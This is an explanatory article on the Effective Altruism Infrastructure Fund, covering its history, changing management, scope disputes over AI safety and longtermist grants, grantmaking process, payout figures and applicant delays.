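# The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund: its scope, grants, money and independence

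## What the fund is and who has run it

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) is a small grantmaker that funds work meant to make other charitable work more effective. It collects donations from the public and spends them on student and city groups, fundraising platforms, podcasts, training programmes and research into which of the world's problems to prioritise. It began in 2017 as the EA Community Fund, became the EA Meta Fund in October 2018, and had its present name by January 2021. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), runs it alongside three other funds. CEA also organises conferences, supports local groups and hosts a discussion site, the EA Forum.

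Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Its followers disagree about what those ways are. Some give to cheap, well-studied health programmes in poor countries, and some campaign against factory farming. Others, called longtermists, believe that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Many longtermists therefore work to prevent catastrophes that could cut that future short.

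EAIF's sister funds follow these divisions. The Global Health and Development Fund makes grants that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. The Animal Welfare Fund pays for work to improve the lives of animals, especially farmed animals. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for work on catastrophic risks, mainly those from AI. Its managers closed it in August 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. All of this counts as direct work, while EAIF pays for meta work, which helps other projects do good by finding people, money or knowledge for them. Much of that is community building, which means starting and supporting groups of people who want to act on EA ideas. Some is field-building, which brings people and institutions into work on one problem, such as AI safety.

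The fund's payouts are modest. The latest payout report on its page, EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, is dated the second quarter of 2024 and lists $1,386,854 for 41 grantees, or about $34,000 each. The previous report, from the second quarter of 2023, lists $2,079,927 for 83 grantees. The reports appear at irregular intervals, so they are a poor guide to annual totals. The fund made further grants in the second half of 2024, including about $6,200 for a podcast called *Hear This Idea* and $93,000 towards the first paid chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia. For comparison, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in its nine years, EA Funds reported when the LTFF closed. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, according to Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff.

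### Why anyone pays for meta work

The argument for the fund is that its grants may do more good than giving the same money directly to charities. A dollar spent on finding new donors may bring several dollars to a charity that hands out mosquito nets, and a grant that steers one capable graduate into a useful career may be worth more than anything that graduate would have donated.

Giving What We Can, a partner organisation, invites people at CEA's conferences to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. It estimates that each full pledge brings these charities $15,000 over its lifetime that they would not otherwise have received, and it counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one. Zach and Oscar report 151 full pledges and 205 trial pledges from the 2025 events, which is equivalent to 171.5 full pledges, or about $2.6 million. By the same estimate, EAIF's $93,000 for Australia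 would earn back its cost if it led to just over six extra full pledges.

A pledge is "extra" only if the person would not have made it anyway, and Zach and Oscar had not yet tried to work out how much of the $2.6 million CEA could take credit for. The effect of a podcast, or of research that compares causes, is even harder to measure, because it has no comparable unit and may take years to change what anybody does. EA Funds acknowledges to donors that people who want their money to help others "with as little ambiguity as possible" may prefer to give elsewhere.

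Jacob Davis put the objection less kindly in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), arguing that the movement increasingly limits its concern to other effective altruists. For EAIF the charge is half true by design, since its job is to fund EA projects. Answering it would require evidence that the money multiplies further down the line. Where that evidence is thin, a donor is mostly relying on the judgement of the people who pick the grants, so it matters a good deal who they have been. The fund's page gives disagreement with the managers' views as the main reason not to donate.

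### Nick Beckstead alone, 2017–2018

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) built EA Funds in early 2017, while taking part in Y Combinator, a programme for start-up companies. CEA's *EA Funds* (2018) gives two reasons for having a few experts choose where everyone's donations go. People who set up a monthly donation rarely look at it again, and it is wasteful for every donor to repeat the same research. CEA took its experts from GiveWell and from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025). Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy managed both the EA Community Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, without a committee.

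The idea was that Beckstead would keep finding good grants that Open Philanthropy could not make, and could send the funds' money to them with little extra work. In practice, the money mostly sat unspent. Evan (2018) complained in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* that neither fund had made a grant between January and April, and that the improvements CEA expected to announce before July had not appeared by 22 July. CEA admitted in its update that it had put EA Funds aside early in the year in favour of other projects, and should have been more open about this.

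By then Beckstead had already asked to leave. In an explanation that CEA published in August 2018, he said he had found fewer grants than he expected that Open Philanthropy could not make itself, partly because its budget for these areas had grown faster than he foresaw. He still could not make some of its existing grants larger while working there, which was a large part of why he had used the two funds as he had. He could have looked for other opportunities, but he thought his time was better spent at Open Philanthropy, especially as other funders with smaller budgets and more time were entering these areas. He argued that the funds should be run by people who had no other way of making most of their grants.

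His last round fits that account. In *July 2018*, Beckstead (2018) recommended $526,000 from the fund, three quarters of it ($393,939) to Founders Pledge, which persuades entrepreneurs to promise part of their proceeds to charity. The rest went to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours and to CEA, both of which also received money from the LTFF in the same round. Beckstead treated the two funds' grants as a single decision. The recipients were established organisations getting larger grants, and donors hardly needed a separate fund to support them.

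CEA had assumed that managers from the two big institutions would easily find grants as good as their employers' own, but it no longer believed this was always true. It had also come to worry about the narrow range of opinion these managers brought to the community's funding decisions.

### Committees, 2018–2025

A committee replaced the fund's single manager. *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, which CEA published on 27 October 2018, named Luke Ding as chair, with Alex Foster, Tara Mac Aulay, Denise Melchin and Matt Wage as members and Beckstead as adviser. The new team renamed the fund the EA Meta Fund, which they thought better described the grants they intended to make. CEA expected several managers to write fuller explanations than one could, hear of more projects through their combined contacts, and bring more points of view. It also wanted more people to learn grantmaking.

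The committee did reach smaller projects, at least at the start. In its first round it divided $129,000 among eight groups, from $45,000 for 80,000 Hours to $5,000 for a community hub in Berkeley (Ding, Foster and colleagues 2018, *November 2018*). That was a quarter of the money in Beckstead's last round, shared among more than twice as many recipients. Five of the eight had received nothing from either of Beckstead's funds in July.

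*Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) records that Mac Aulay left in mid-2019 to concentrate on a start-up and that Peter McIntyre of 80,000 Hours joined. The exact date of the next renaming is unclear, but CEA's own copy of that announcement, last updated on 14 January 2021, already uses the name Infrastructure Fund.

Two months later the membership changed almost completely. On 23 March 2021 EA Funds announced a committee of three: Max Daniel, a researcher and project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours; and Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They would serve two-year terms, with the first round as a trial. Ben Kuhn joined as a guest manager for that round, an experiment meant to bring in other views and try out possible recruits. Jonas Vollmer, then head of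 EA Funds, acted as chair until Daniel took over soon afterwards.

EA Funds recruited managers by nomination. It asked existing managers, trustees and advisers whom to approach, and received 66 new applications for the three funds that worked by committee. Candidates wrote a trial grant evaluation or sent in earlier work, and in most cases two or more reviewers marked it without knowing whose it was. EA Funds defended the closed process by saying that managers control large sums and see sensitive information, so it wanted people whose record it could check. It also argued that managers with many contacts do better. One would-be applicant pointed out that people outside this network could not put themselves forward.

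Another reader noticed that everyone connected with the fund seemed to be a strong longtermist, although the fund paid for community building across the whole movement. EA Funds agreed that more variety would help and said it hoped to appoint permanent managers with nearer-term concerns. It mentioned that Kuhn worked on such issues, but he was a guest for only one round, which did little to balance the fund. EA Funds also pointed out that a longtermist manager can weigh causes impartially and still be a poor representative of people who reached other conclusions.

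Daniel, who had since joined Open Philanthropy's staff, stepped down on 2 August 2023, while EA Funds was separating from that funder. Caleb Parikh, the project lead of EA Funds, became acting chair. That December, Parikh and Zhang (2023) proposed narrowing the fund to "principles-first" EA. This means supporting the community and its way of choosing between causes, without favouring one cause in advance.

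In February 2024 Parikh and Tom Barnes were the only people working on EAIF. Harri Besceli and Jamie Harris joined later that year. Parikh remained chair while Besceli took over more and more of the duties. Besceli thought the title would probably follow, but the team had not decided. At least five people had by then headed the fund in seven years, including Vollmer as interim head, and all of them had other work at the same time.

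### The search for a full-time head, 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and EA Funds merged on 1 July 2025. In January 2026, Loïc Watine, previously chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, joined as Director of EA Funds. In *CEA is hiring for a Director of EA Funds*, CEA had asked for a leader who would move at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The funds were far from that scale, and Zach and Oscar wrote that all except the Animal Welfare Fund were in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire people to lead them.

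After three months Watine came to much the same view. Watine meant to keep using part-time managers for their expertise and contacts, but thought that setting strategy, winning donors' trust, seeking out good projects and explaining decisions in public all slipped when nobody did them full-time. The evidence was the Animal Welfare Fund, which went from raising roughly $3 million a year to about $10 million after Karolina Sarek began to lead it full-time. This is encouraging, but it comes from one fund over little more than a year, and money raised is a poor guide to whether the grants improved.

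The departing managers of the LTFF held nearly the opposite view. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) argues that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund and seldom know any area deeply enough to back a good idea that others overlook. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of their week running organisations or doing research. But the post also says that grantmaking inside CEA benefits greatly from dedicated staff, particularly for processing large numbers of small applications. Most of EAIF's grants are small, so the two sides disagree less on this point than it first appears.

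The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) advertised for a full-time Head of EAIF in April 2026. The new head would also run a smaller version of CEA's Community Building Grants, a separate programme, with its own sources of money, that funds professional organisers of city and national EA groups. The advertisement, *Head of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, set a deadline of 23 April, which CEA then extended to 3 May. CEA advertised the job again in July, with a deadline of 10 August. On 23 November a job board still listed the vacancy, and in that version CEA offered a base salary of $203,433 in the United States and said it would review applications as they came in.

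Job boards often leave up listings for filled jobs, so the November listing is weak evidence by itself. The second advertisement is better evidence that the spring search did not find a head. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an appointment. The Transformative AI Fund has had a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, since it opened in August.

The vacancy delays strategic decisions as well as administration. Watine left the new head to decide how EAIF should position itself among other funders, which kinds of grant it should prioritize, and what case it should make to donors.

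## What counts as infrastructure, and where AI safety groups fit

Meta work spans causes, so some projects could fit either EAIF or one of its sister funds. A student AI safety group, for example, builds community, which is EAIF's remit, and also aims to prevent a catastrophe, which was the LTFF's. The managers set a rule for such cases in 2021 and have changed it twice since.

### The 2021 rule and two disputed grants

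In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the report on its first round, the committee appointed that year said EAIF would fund a longtermist project if the applicant had chosen EAIF over the LTFF, if the work was meta or built infrastructure "in some sense", or if it spanned several causes. Taken literally, the rule required only one of these conditions, so an applicant could bring almost any longtermist project into scope by applying to EAIF. The managers also aimed to balance different worldviews according to how plausible the committee found them, so grant decisions depended a good deal on who sat on the committee.

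Two of the round's 26 grants soon tested the rule. One gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which brings British policymakers together with researchers who study extreme risks. The other gave Jakob Lohmar $88,557 to write an Oxford doctoral thesis on longtermism. He planned to ask, among other things, whether any moral reason can outweigh the enormous value at stake in the long-run future.

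One donor thought both grants were good but would have put them in the LTFF, and suggested that the managers charge such grants to that fund. Another compared the overlap to a tax on people who want to support meta work but not longtermism, since they could no longer fund meta work without also funding longtermism. The director of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that EAIF had funded, saw no problem in this round but worried about later ones. The director's concern was that if committed longtermists could spend EAIF's money on projects that the LTFF would also consider, EAIF might become a second LTFF, and groups with other priorities would have nowhere to apply.

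Michelle Hutchinson, who had investigated both grants, replied that they fitted the scope fairly clearly. She thought CLTR made policymakers more likely to use EA principles in their decisions. She said someone could disagree if they thought EAIF should only build the EA community, or should only fund organisations whose mix of causes matched the movement's. She thought either restriction would make the fund worse, but agreed that its scope needed a clearer definition.

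Max Daniel responded to the suggestion about moving grants between funds by saying he would want to look at any grant the LTFF handed over, because donors would hold him responsible for it. He guessed that this would take ten minutes in half the cases and at least another hour in the rest. He also said he couldn't simply trust the other committee's verdict, because large disagreements were common even within his own.

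Hutchinson's defence works better for Lohmar than for CLTR. A thesis on how much the far future should count is research into how to choose between causes, which is infrastructure on almost any definition. CLTR's grant was for "improving the UK's resilience to existential and global catastrophic risks", which sounds like direct policy work. If persuading officials to take a risk seriously counts as infrastructure, almost any advocacy seems to count too.

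### University groups move to Open Philanthropy, 2022

In August 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) stopped taking applications from any university group that could apply to Open Philanthropy's new University Organizer Fellowship. Besides EA groups, the fellowship covered student groups for longtermism, rationality, forecasting, biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI, so AI safety groups also lost access to EAIF. EAIF referred animal welfare groups to the Animal Welfare Fund. Students could still apply to EAIF for money to learn about AI safety, and several groups could apply for money to hold a joint retreat, but a single university group could no longer apply for its running costs.

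Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues noted in *September-December 2021* that EA university groups tended to be accepted more often than other applicants. By the time of the decision, EAIF was accepting just under 85% of university groups, while Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68%. EAIF took the difference as a sign that Open Philanthropy's bar might be somewhat higher. That may be right, but Open Philanthropy was inviting a wider range of groups, so differences between the applicants could explain some of the gap.

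Daniel and Emma Williamson, an assistant fund manager, wrote the explanation. They agreed with Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy that student organisers have an outsized effect on the community and its culture. They therefore considered decisions about these organisers high-stakes and thought a funder with staff time for strategy should make them. EAIF had been short of people for months, so it in effect gave up the groups. The two also thought that a lower acceptance rate was probably right, but admitted that they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy on this.

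They conceded that errors would become more correlated. Suppose two funders each wrongly reject one good group in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will reject only one good group in 25, whereas a single funder would reject one in five. The real increase in wrongful rejections was probably smaller, since the two funders thought alike on many questions and Open Philanthropy let rejected groups reapply, usually after at least three months. Organisers would also lose the monthly check-ins that came with an EAIF grant, and some might be more nervous about approaching a funder that made so many other decisions in the field.

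### The principles-first plan

The 2022 decision removed one category of applicant, but the plan of December 2023 would have changed the purpose of the whole fund. *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Parikh and Zhang, 2023) reports that EAIF had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million since the start of 2020. The money had gone to local EA groups and podcasts, but also to rationality meetups, AI safety retreats and fundraising for global health. EAIF had even backed some early-stage global health projects, because it was a catch-all for work that no other fund clearly covered.

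Caleb Parikh, who wrote the memo behind the plan, argued that nobody could judge a fund with so many aims. To choose between a group that sends its members into global health and one that sends them into AI safety, a manager must first decide how much a career in one field is worth relative to a career in the other. That is a philosophical question with no agreed answer. Even Parikh, who led EA Funds, found it hard to tell how well EAIF was doing. Small donors had less time to work it out, and the fund needed them more as it moved away from Open Philanthropy's money.

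This argument supports having one purpose, but not any particular one. Parikh chose the EA community itself, partly because meta work for a single cause could seek money from that cause's funders, while few funders supported people who had not settled on a cause in advance. The organisations that sustained the community might each switch to direct work, even if they all wanted more spent on the community. Parikh also thought that EA had become too focused on recruiting and had recently done little to identify new problems worth working on.

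Under the new definition, EAIF would support people trying to do the most good "from a scope-sensitive and impartial welfarist view". Such people care how many individuals an action helps, give no one extra weight for being near or familiar, and judge outcomes by well-being. The definition doesn't favor any cause, but it does favor some moral theories over others. One commenter illustrated this with male chicks, which the egg industry kills within days of hatching. Banning this is urgent if killing is wrong in itself, but much less urgent if only welfare counts, because the chicks live so briefly. Someone on the fund's side replied that welfarism is broad enough that this isn't a serious worry.

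Parikh and Zhang tried the definition on invented applications.

| Verdict | Invented application | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Podcast with new thinking from a range of causes | $25,000 |
| In scope | Student magazine on issues such as biosecurity and factory farming | $9,000 |
| In scope | National coordinator for EA Colombia, for six months | $12,000 |
| In scope | Independent organisation that compares causes and advises donors | $500,000 |
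| Unclear | EA group for professionals in a US tech hub | $45,000 |
| Unclear | Summer housing for 15 students on internships in EA hubs | $40,000 |
| Out of scope | Biology PhD student's month at a think tank, studying how intelligence agencies monitor risks | $6,000 |
| Out of scope | Fundraising in Singapore for global health charities | $170,000 |
| Out of scope | Programmes to increase the positive impact of biomedical engineers and scientists | $75,000 |

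The magazine is the most useful example because it counts as infrastructure even though its two topics, biosecurity and factory farming, each belong to another fund. The two unclear cases depend on content. The LTFF should pay if the professionals' group mostly discussed AI safety, or if the interns mostly worked on longtermist causes. But an organiser has to apply before the year's meetings take place, and members in a tech hub may well turn to AI whatever the organiser wrote in the application.

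Parikh and Zhang also listed types of project that would fall outside the new scope, including local AI safety or animal welfare groups, university global health clubs, and introductory AI safety websites such as AIsafety.com. They stressed that many of these might still be excellent. Anyone doing meta work for one cause should apply to that cause's fund, which for AI safety was the LTFF.

### Objections to the plan

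This advice didn't help global health projects because, as a commenter pointed out, the Global Health and Development Fund did not accept applications and mostly made large grants to established organisations. Linch Zhang agreed that this was the plan's most important short-term problem, but doubted that the health fund's donors wanted to pay for meta work, or that anyone good was willing to assess it. Another reply from the fund's side questioned whether such work could do more good than giving to GiveWell's recommended charities. The commenter answered that it might not need to. If a new charity is half as good as GiveWell's picks and draws $1 million a year from donors who would otherwise have given to ineffective charities, it does as much good as giving $500,000 a year to a GiveWell charity. The premise that other funders would cover cause-specific work was therefore sound for AI and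 animals, but not for global health, one of the movement's main causes.

Other readers asked where exactly the line ran, for example for a biologist who was 75% likely to work on biological risks and 25% likely to work on global health. The fund's off-the-cuff answer was that this person should probably apply to EAIF, since what mattered was whether people used EA principles to choose a career. The fund did not want to publish precise criteria because it feared applicants would tailor their applications to them, and it could transfer any application sent to the wrong place. One reader worried that people would present single-cause projects as principles-first ones, and the fund shared this worry but offered no remedy. There was already strong pressure to do the reverse and present general projects as work on catastrophic risk.

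A more awkward problem is that the plan can favour work whose results are hard to track. The managers approved $6,050 to free the philosopher Richard Chappell from teaching one course so that he could write more about EA ideas, a project they thought fit the principles-first vision closely. Zhang admitted in March 2024 that the benefits of such work are diffuse and harder to track than those of recruitment, and that this might be an unavoidable drawback of the new approach (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Yet the plan started from the premise that nobody could tell how well EAIF was doing. Narrowing the fund spares its managers from comparing unlike careers, but may make its results harder to see.

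### AI safety grants before and after the plan

Parikh and Zhang offered the scheme for comment without committing the fund to it. In spring 2024 the managers still called the strategy tentative, and wrote only that they would be "less inclined" to fund movement building for particular causes. One of them described the change as a division of labour. Open Philanthropy was spending far more on cause-specific meta work, so the principles-first share of all meta funding would probably fall whatever EAIF did.

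EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from all four funds between 2017 and 2025. Each public grant is listed with its fund, recipient, amount and a short project summary. Longterm Wiki, a site that copies these entries, attributes the first three grants below to EAIF. The other figures come from EAIF's reports and posts.

| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Training for Good: staff and stipends to help trainees enter AI governance, journalism and other careers | about $593,000 |
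| 2022–23 | UC Berkeley's EA group and new AI safety group: food, marketing and an organiser's salary | about $39,000 |
| January 2023 | Emily Grundy: 16 days' work to help AI Safety Support evaluate its impact | $5,930 |
| First half of 2023 | Training for Good: placements for eight graduates at EU think tanks, focused on emerging technology | $114,411 |
| First half of 2023 | *Hear This Idea*: a year of the podcast, including a series on AI risk | $35,328 |
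| Reported in 2025 | Unnamed organisation whose alumni publish AI alignment papers, among other things | $393,510 |

Before the plan, EAIF's AI safety funding ranged from a campus group's food to a six-figure training programme. EAIF gave Training for Good the $114,411 partly because three of the five people in an earlier, smaller fellowship already had permanent jobs in EU policy, as Barnes, Zhang and colleagues report in *June 2023* (2023). Some managers worried that the programme would draw people to Brussels who could have done more in Washington.

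The $393,510 grant seems at first to breach the plan. In a 2025 appeal for donations, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) described the recipient as an established organisation that had received thousands of applications and worked closely with hundreds of promising participants. Some of its alumni had published alignment papers at top AI conferences, and others had done well in policy. The organisation had asked to stay anonymous for now. EAIF presented it as one of the successful projects turning to the fund because Open Philanthropy had stepped back from some areas.

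But a programme can produce alumni who write alignment papers without being an AI safety programme. A course in clear thinking for talented students could do so, and it would easily fit the plan. In December 2024 Jamie Harris, one of the two people then running EAIF, had offered to fill gaps left by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. He thought rationality programmes and work with people under 18 were the gaps most clearly within EAIF's scope.

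The fund's accounts also suggest that it did not class the grant as cause-specific. Besceli (2025) reports that EAIF granted $86,574 in 2024 for community building around particular causes or career paths, or 6% of that year's grants. He describes the 2025 split as similar, which would put the category at about $144,000 of the $2.4 million granted by November. The $393,510 grant is larger than either figure, so the managers most likely counted it under another category, and they may have been right to.

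The drop in the table is weak evidence that EAIF changed its plans, because the fund had shrunk so much by 2024 that its spending on particular causes would have fallen steeply under any plan. Training for Good's $593,000 grant in 2022 was nearly seven times the whole cause-specific category in 2024, but it made up only roughly 5% of the about $11.3 million in grants that EAIF recommended in 2022.

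Some other grants are borderline. Between June 2023 and March 2024, EAIF gave a medical doctor about $16,000 for a career change, probably into biosecurity, although Parikh and Zhang had ruled out a similar case in their list. The grant may predate the plan, since that period began before it. Late in 2024, EAIF gave Alfredo Parra $59,000 for research and community building on extreme pain in humans. This grant focuses on a single problem, but few people work on it, and Parikh had hoped to fund research into neglected problems that might deserve more attention. This evidence suggests that the plan changed what the managers looked for more than what they would refuse. Harris likewise told applicants that they did not need to be "fully 'principles first'".

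### Where AI safety groups can apply in 2026

The fund's public description is still broad. EA Funds lists longtermism among the areas EAIF covers, and recruiting talented people to work on important problems among its aims. An AI safety group could reasonably think its work was within the fund's scope. But when Loïc Watine of EA Funds described EAIF's work in spring 2026, he mentioned effective giving, community building, communicating EA ideas to new audiences, and research that compares causes, but not AI safety. He also wanted the fund to support projects that CEA would not take on itself.

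Until a new head sets the fund's focus, a group that discusses several causes, including AI, has a fair case for applying to EAIF. If it is a professional city or national EA group, it can also apply for CEA's Community Building Grants, which EA Funds began to assess in 2026, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Transitioning the community building grants program*. A group devoted to AI safety alone should probably start with the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor.

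The largest alternative funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures records a grant of about $954,911 over two years to ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps for people early in their careers. That is about two thirds of what EAIF granted in total in 2024.

Smaller projects may do better with Manifund, a platform that gives budgets to individual "regrantors" who choose the recipients. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total, including $60,000 for a fellowship for people who blog about AI. The average grant is about $15,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, is another option. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the 2025 round introduced pledges to match what a recipient raises from other donors. These would suit a group that already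 has some supporters.

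## How grants are chosen and what is known of their results

### From application to payment

Applicants to EAIF start by filling in an online form, which takes less than an hour, according to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*. There is no deadline, and they can ask for $1,000 to $500,000. Until mid-2021, the fund worked in rounds. In the spring 2021 round, it received 79 applications, turned down 21 without a full assessment and chose 25 of the other 58, at a cost of about $1.2 million, according to *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more funding*. However, the final list had 26 grants.

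Managers quickly refuse, or "desk reject", projects that are out of scope or clearly below the funding bar, the expected value a project must reach to get money. Every other application goes to one manager, the primary investigator, who questions the applicant and usually speaks to references. Michael Aird, who assessed grants alongside Buck Shlegeris, guessed in an email that managers consulted about three outsiders for each grant they approved. He also thought they spent roughly an hour per $10,000 granted, though he had not checked. At that rate, the average grant of the spring 2021 round, about $47,000, would have got less than five hours. Spending so little time made Aird uneasy when he joined, but he came to think it made sense.

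The investigator then puts the grant to a vote. Colleagues have five days to score it, the investigator's score counts double, and the grant passes if the weighted average exceeds a threshold. Aird did not give the threshold, but the ARM Fund, which funds work on AI risk, describes a similar system in *Our grantmaking process*. Its managers score each grant from -5 to +5, and a grant needs an average of probably 2.5 to 3. If EAIF used that scale, and the investigator gave a project 4 while one colleague gave it 1, the plain average would be 2.5 but the weighted average would be 3.

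According to Aird, only about two people usually voted, and the result usually matched the investigator's recommendation. In practice, therefore, one part-time manager decided most grants, with a colleague as a check.

In the discussion under *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, an applicant's complaint, Caleb Parikh described the remaining steps. The chair reviews the assessment, outside advisers look for risks, and the chair tells the applicant the decision, subject to legal review. Legal review can delay a grant because the fund has to show that its money benefits the public, which is hard for something like mental health support. Zhang and colleagues report that EAIF approved 49 grants between June 2023 and March 2024 and paid 41. The unpaid grants were worth about $311,000, and at least two were waiting for due diligence.

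Such a quick process favours people the managers already know. In the public question session *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*, Barnes (2024) listed a lack of references among applicants' common mistakes and called the process "extremely noisy", so that one rejection means little. According to another answer in that session, community members and people with recognisable credentials often take much less time to assess than strangers, but too much insularity would probably harm the community in the long run.

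### Marginal grants and the funding bar

A marginal grant is the first one a fund would drop if it had slightly less money. In 2023 EAIF illustrated the idea with invented applications, sorted into tiers by whether it would fund them if it had $100,000, $1 million, $5 million or $10 million for the next six months. With $1.2 million, it would fund nearly everything in the two lowest tiers and about $200,000 worth of projects from the $5 million tier. An extra donation therefore pays for projects near the funding threshold, and the fund's best grants are a poor guide to its effect.

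EAIF seems to have become more selective as funding became scarcer. Excluding desk rejections, it approved 51% of applications in 2022, 43% in early 2023 and 28% between June 2023 and March 2024. But EAIF had approved most university groups' applications before it handed those groups to Open Philanthropy in 2022, so its acceptance rate would have fallen without them even if its standards had not changed.

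After the spring 2021 round, Max Daniel said that his most important uncertainty for many decisions was where to set the bar for funding. He could imagine a reasonable strategy under which the committee made fewer than five grants. Michelle Hutchinson often compared funding a project with buying mosquito nets. Shlegeris said that money was seldom the reason for a refusal. More often, the applicant seemed unlikely to be good at the proposed research, and Shlegeris thought it unhealthy to pay people to flounder.

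In 2023 Barnes and colleagues counted a grant as impactful if it was above Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. A year later the managers used CEA as the comparison when they gave Effective Altruism Sweden $9,218 for a three-day conference. With 100 people attending, it would cost $92 a head, far less than CEA's own conferences. The managers reasoned that a donation to EAIF was probably not much more cost-effective than one to CEA, so a project that was clearly more cost-effective than CEA was worth funding. This is a sensible way to rank two conferences, but it doesn't show whether either is worth a donor's money.

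### What the fund has granted

The table combines the fund's payout reports with totals that its managers have given elsewhere. The averages are rounded.

| Period or report | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2020 to late 2023 | 499 | about $18.9 million | $38,000 |
| Payout report, second quarter of 2021 | 26 | $1,221,178 | $47,000 |
| Payout report, fourth quarter of 2021 | not listed | $1,700,346 | |
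| Payout report, first quarter of 2022 | not listed | $2,445,941 | |
| Calendar year 2022 | 264 | $11,265,585 | $43,000 |
| Payout report, second quarter of 2023 | 83 | $2,079,927 | $25,000 |
| Payout report, second quarter of 2024 | 41 | $1,386,854 | $34,000 |
| Calendar year 2024 | 40 | $1.4 million | $35,000 |
| 2025, up to November | 34 | $2.4 million | $71,000 |

The rows overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Adding the five payout reports gives $8.8 million but leaves out 2022, the biggest year. The June 2023 report covers that year, but the total on the fund's page includes only the 2023 grants.

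The rows also don't match the $18.9 million that Parikh and Zhang gave for 2020 to late 2023. The rows from the second quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2023 already add up to $18.7 million, which leaves only about $0.2 million for 2020 and the second half of 2023. The mismatch may arise because some totals include what managers recommended and others what EAIF paid.

The average grant roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The $393,510 grant to the unnamed organisation with alumni in AI alignment may have raised the 2025 average, but if it is included in that figure, the other 33 grants still average about $61,000. The fund had also asked for applications for larger grants. Jamie Harris wrote in *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for* that EAIF would consider grants over $500,000 and was not short of money at the time.

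Besceli (2025) broke down the 2024 grants by type of project.

| Project area, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other EA services and infrastructure | $414,210 | 29% |
| EA groups | $375,700 | 26% |
| Research | $249,811 | 18% |
| EA-related content | $154,800 | 11% |
| Effective giving | $134,488 | 9% |
| Community building for one cause or career path | $86,574 | 6% |
| Individual funding | $9,000 | 1% |

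Besceli also promised a payout report, first within weeks and then, in a correction, within months. EA Funds still had not listed it a year later, in mid-November 2026. For grants since March 2024, including the $2.4 million from 2025, donors have had to rely mostly on short summaries that omit the managers' reasons.

### Three grants from the March 2024 report

The managers were often candid about their doubts when explaining grants. Zhang and colleagues describe a $23,000 grant that covered about 40% of the cost of an office in Amsterdam for people in the movement. The office had hosted 16 events and received 735 visits from 75 outside visitors. Valuing an hour of work there at €50, the managers estimated that the office would produce about €30,000 of value. That is more than EAIF's contribution but well below the full cost, which must have been about $57,000. The grant makes sense if the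 office would have closed without it, or if people who met there went on to do something valuable together. The managers had not yet found a really convincing example of such a collaboration. Linch Zhang also wondered whether funders should instead give the money to the organisations that used the office and let them decide how much to spend on rent.

They were even less hopeful about Astra Kamratowski, who received $7,716 to make two animated videos about EA ideas. Kamratowski's channel had only two videos and few viewers, and the managers estimated, using a model, that the new ones would probably not repay their cost directly. They paid mainly to find out whether they were wrong. This can be a good reason for a small grant if somebody checks the viewing figures afterwards and uses them.

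EAIF approved a much larger grant, $168,000, for the research group Rethink Priorities to improve a model that compares the cost-effectiveness of different causes and to add a tool for dividing a donor's money among them. The managers admired the project because no comparable public model existed, but some thought its default values were poorly justified or too cautious. They also doubted that big funders would follow a model when many other considerations affect their decisions. They thought the project was unlikely to succeed but could do a lot of good if it did, and they made renewal depend on signs that the model could influence major funders. EA Funds now lists a tool of this kind among the fund's achievements but does not say whether any funder has changed a grant because of it.

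### Delays and staffing

Parikh described the process under a complaint from an applicant who treated patients and wanted a grant to support people in the EA community instead. The applicant needed an answer by 24 November 2023. Tom Barnes, the primary investigator, made an initial decision only on 20 November and a final recommendation on 30 November, partly because he had proposed something more complicated than the original plan. At the end of January, EAIF rejected the original application but expressed interest in a different version. In early March, Parikh was still waiting for legal advice on that version, and the applicant had stopped taking new clients.

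Barnes apologised for assessing the application late and for not replying fully when the applicant asked for news in February. Parikh apologised for the poor communication but disputed parts of the account. He said the dates he had given were targets rather than promises, though he accepted that he should have made this clear. In hindsight he thought a plain rejection would have been better. Several other applicants also described long waits or unanswered emails.

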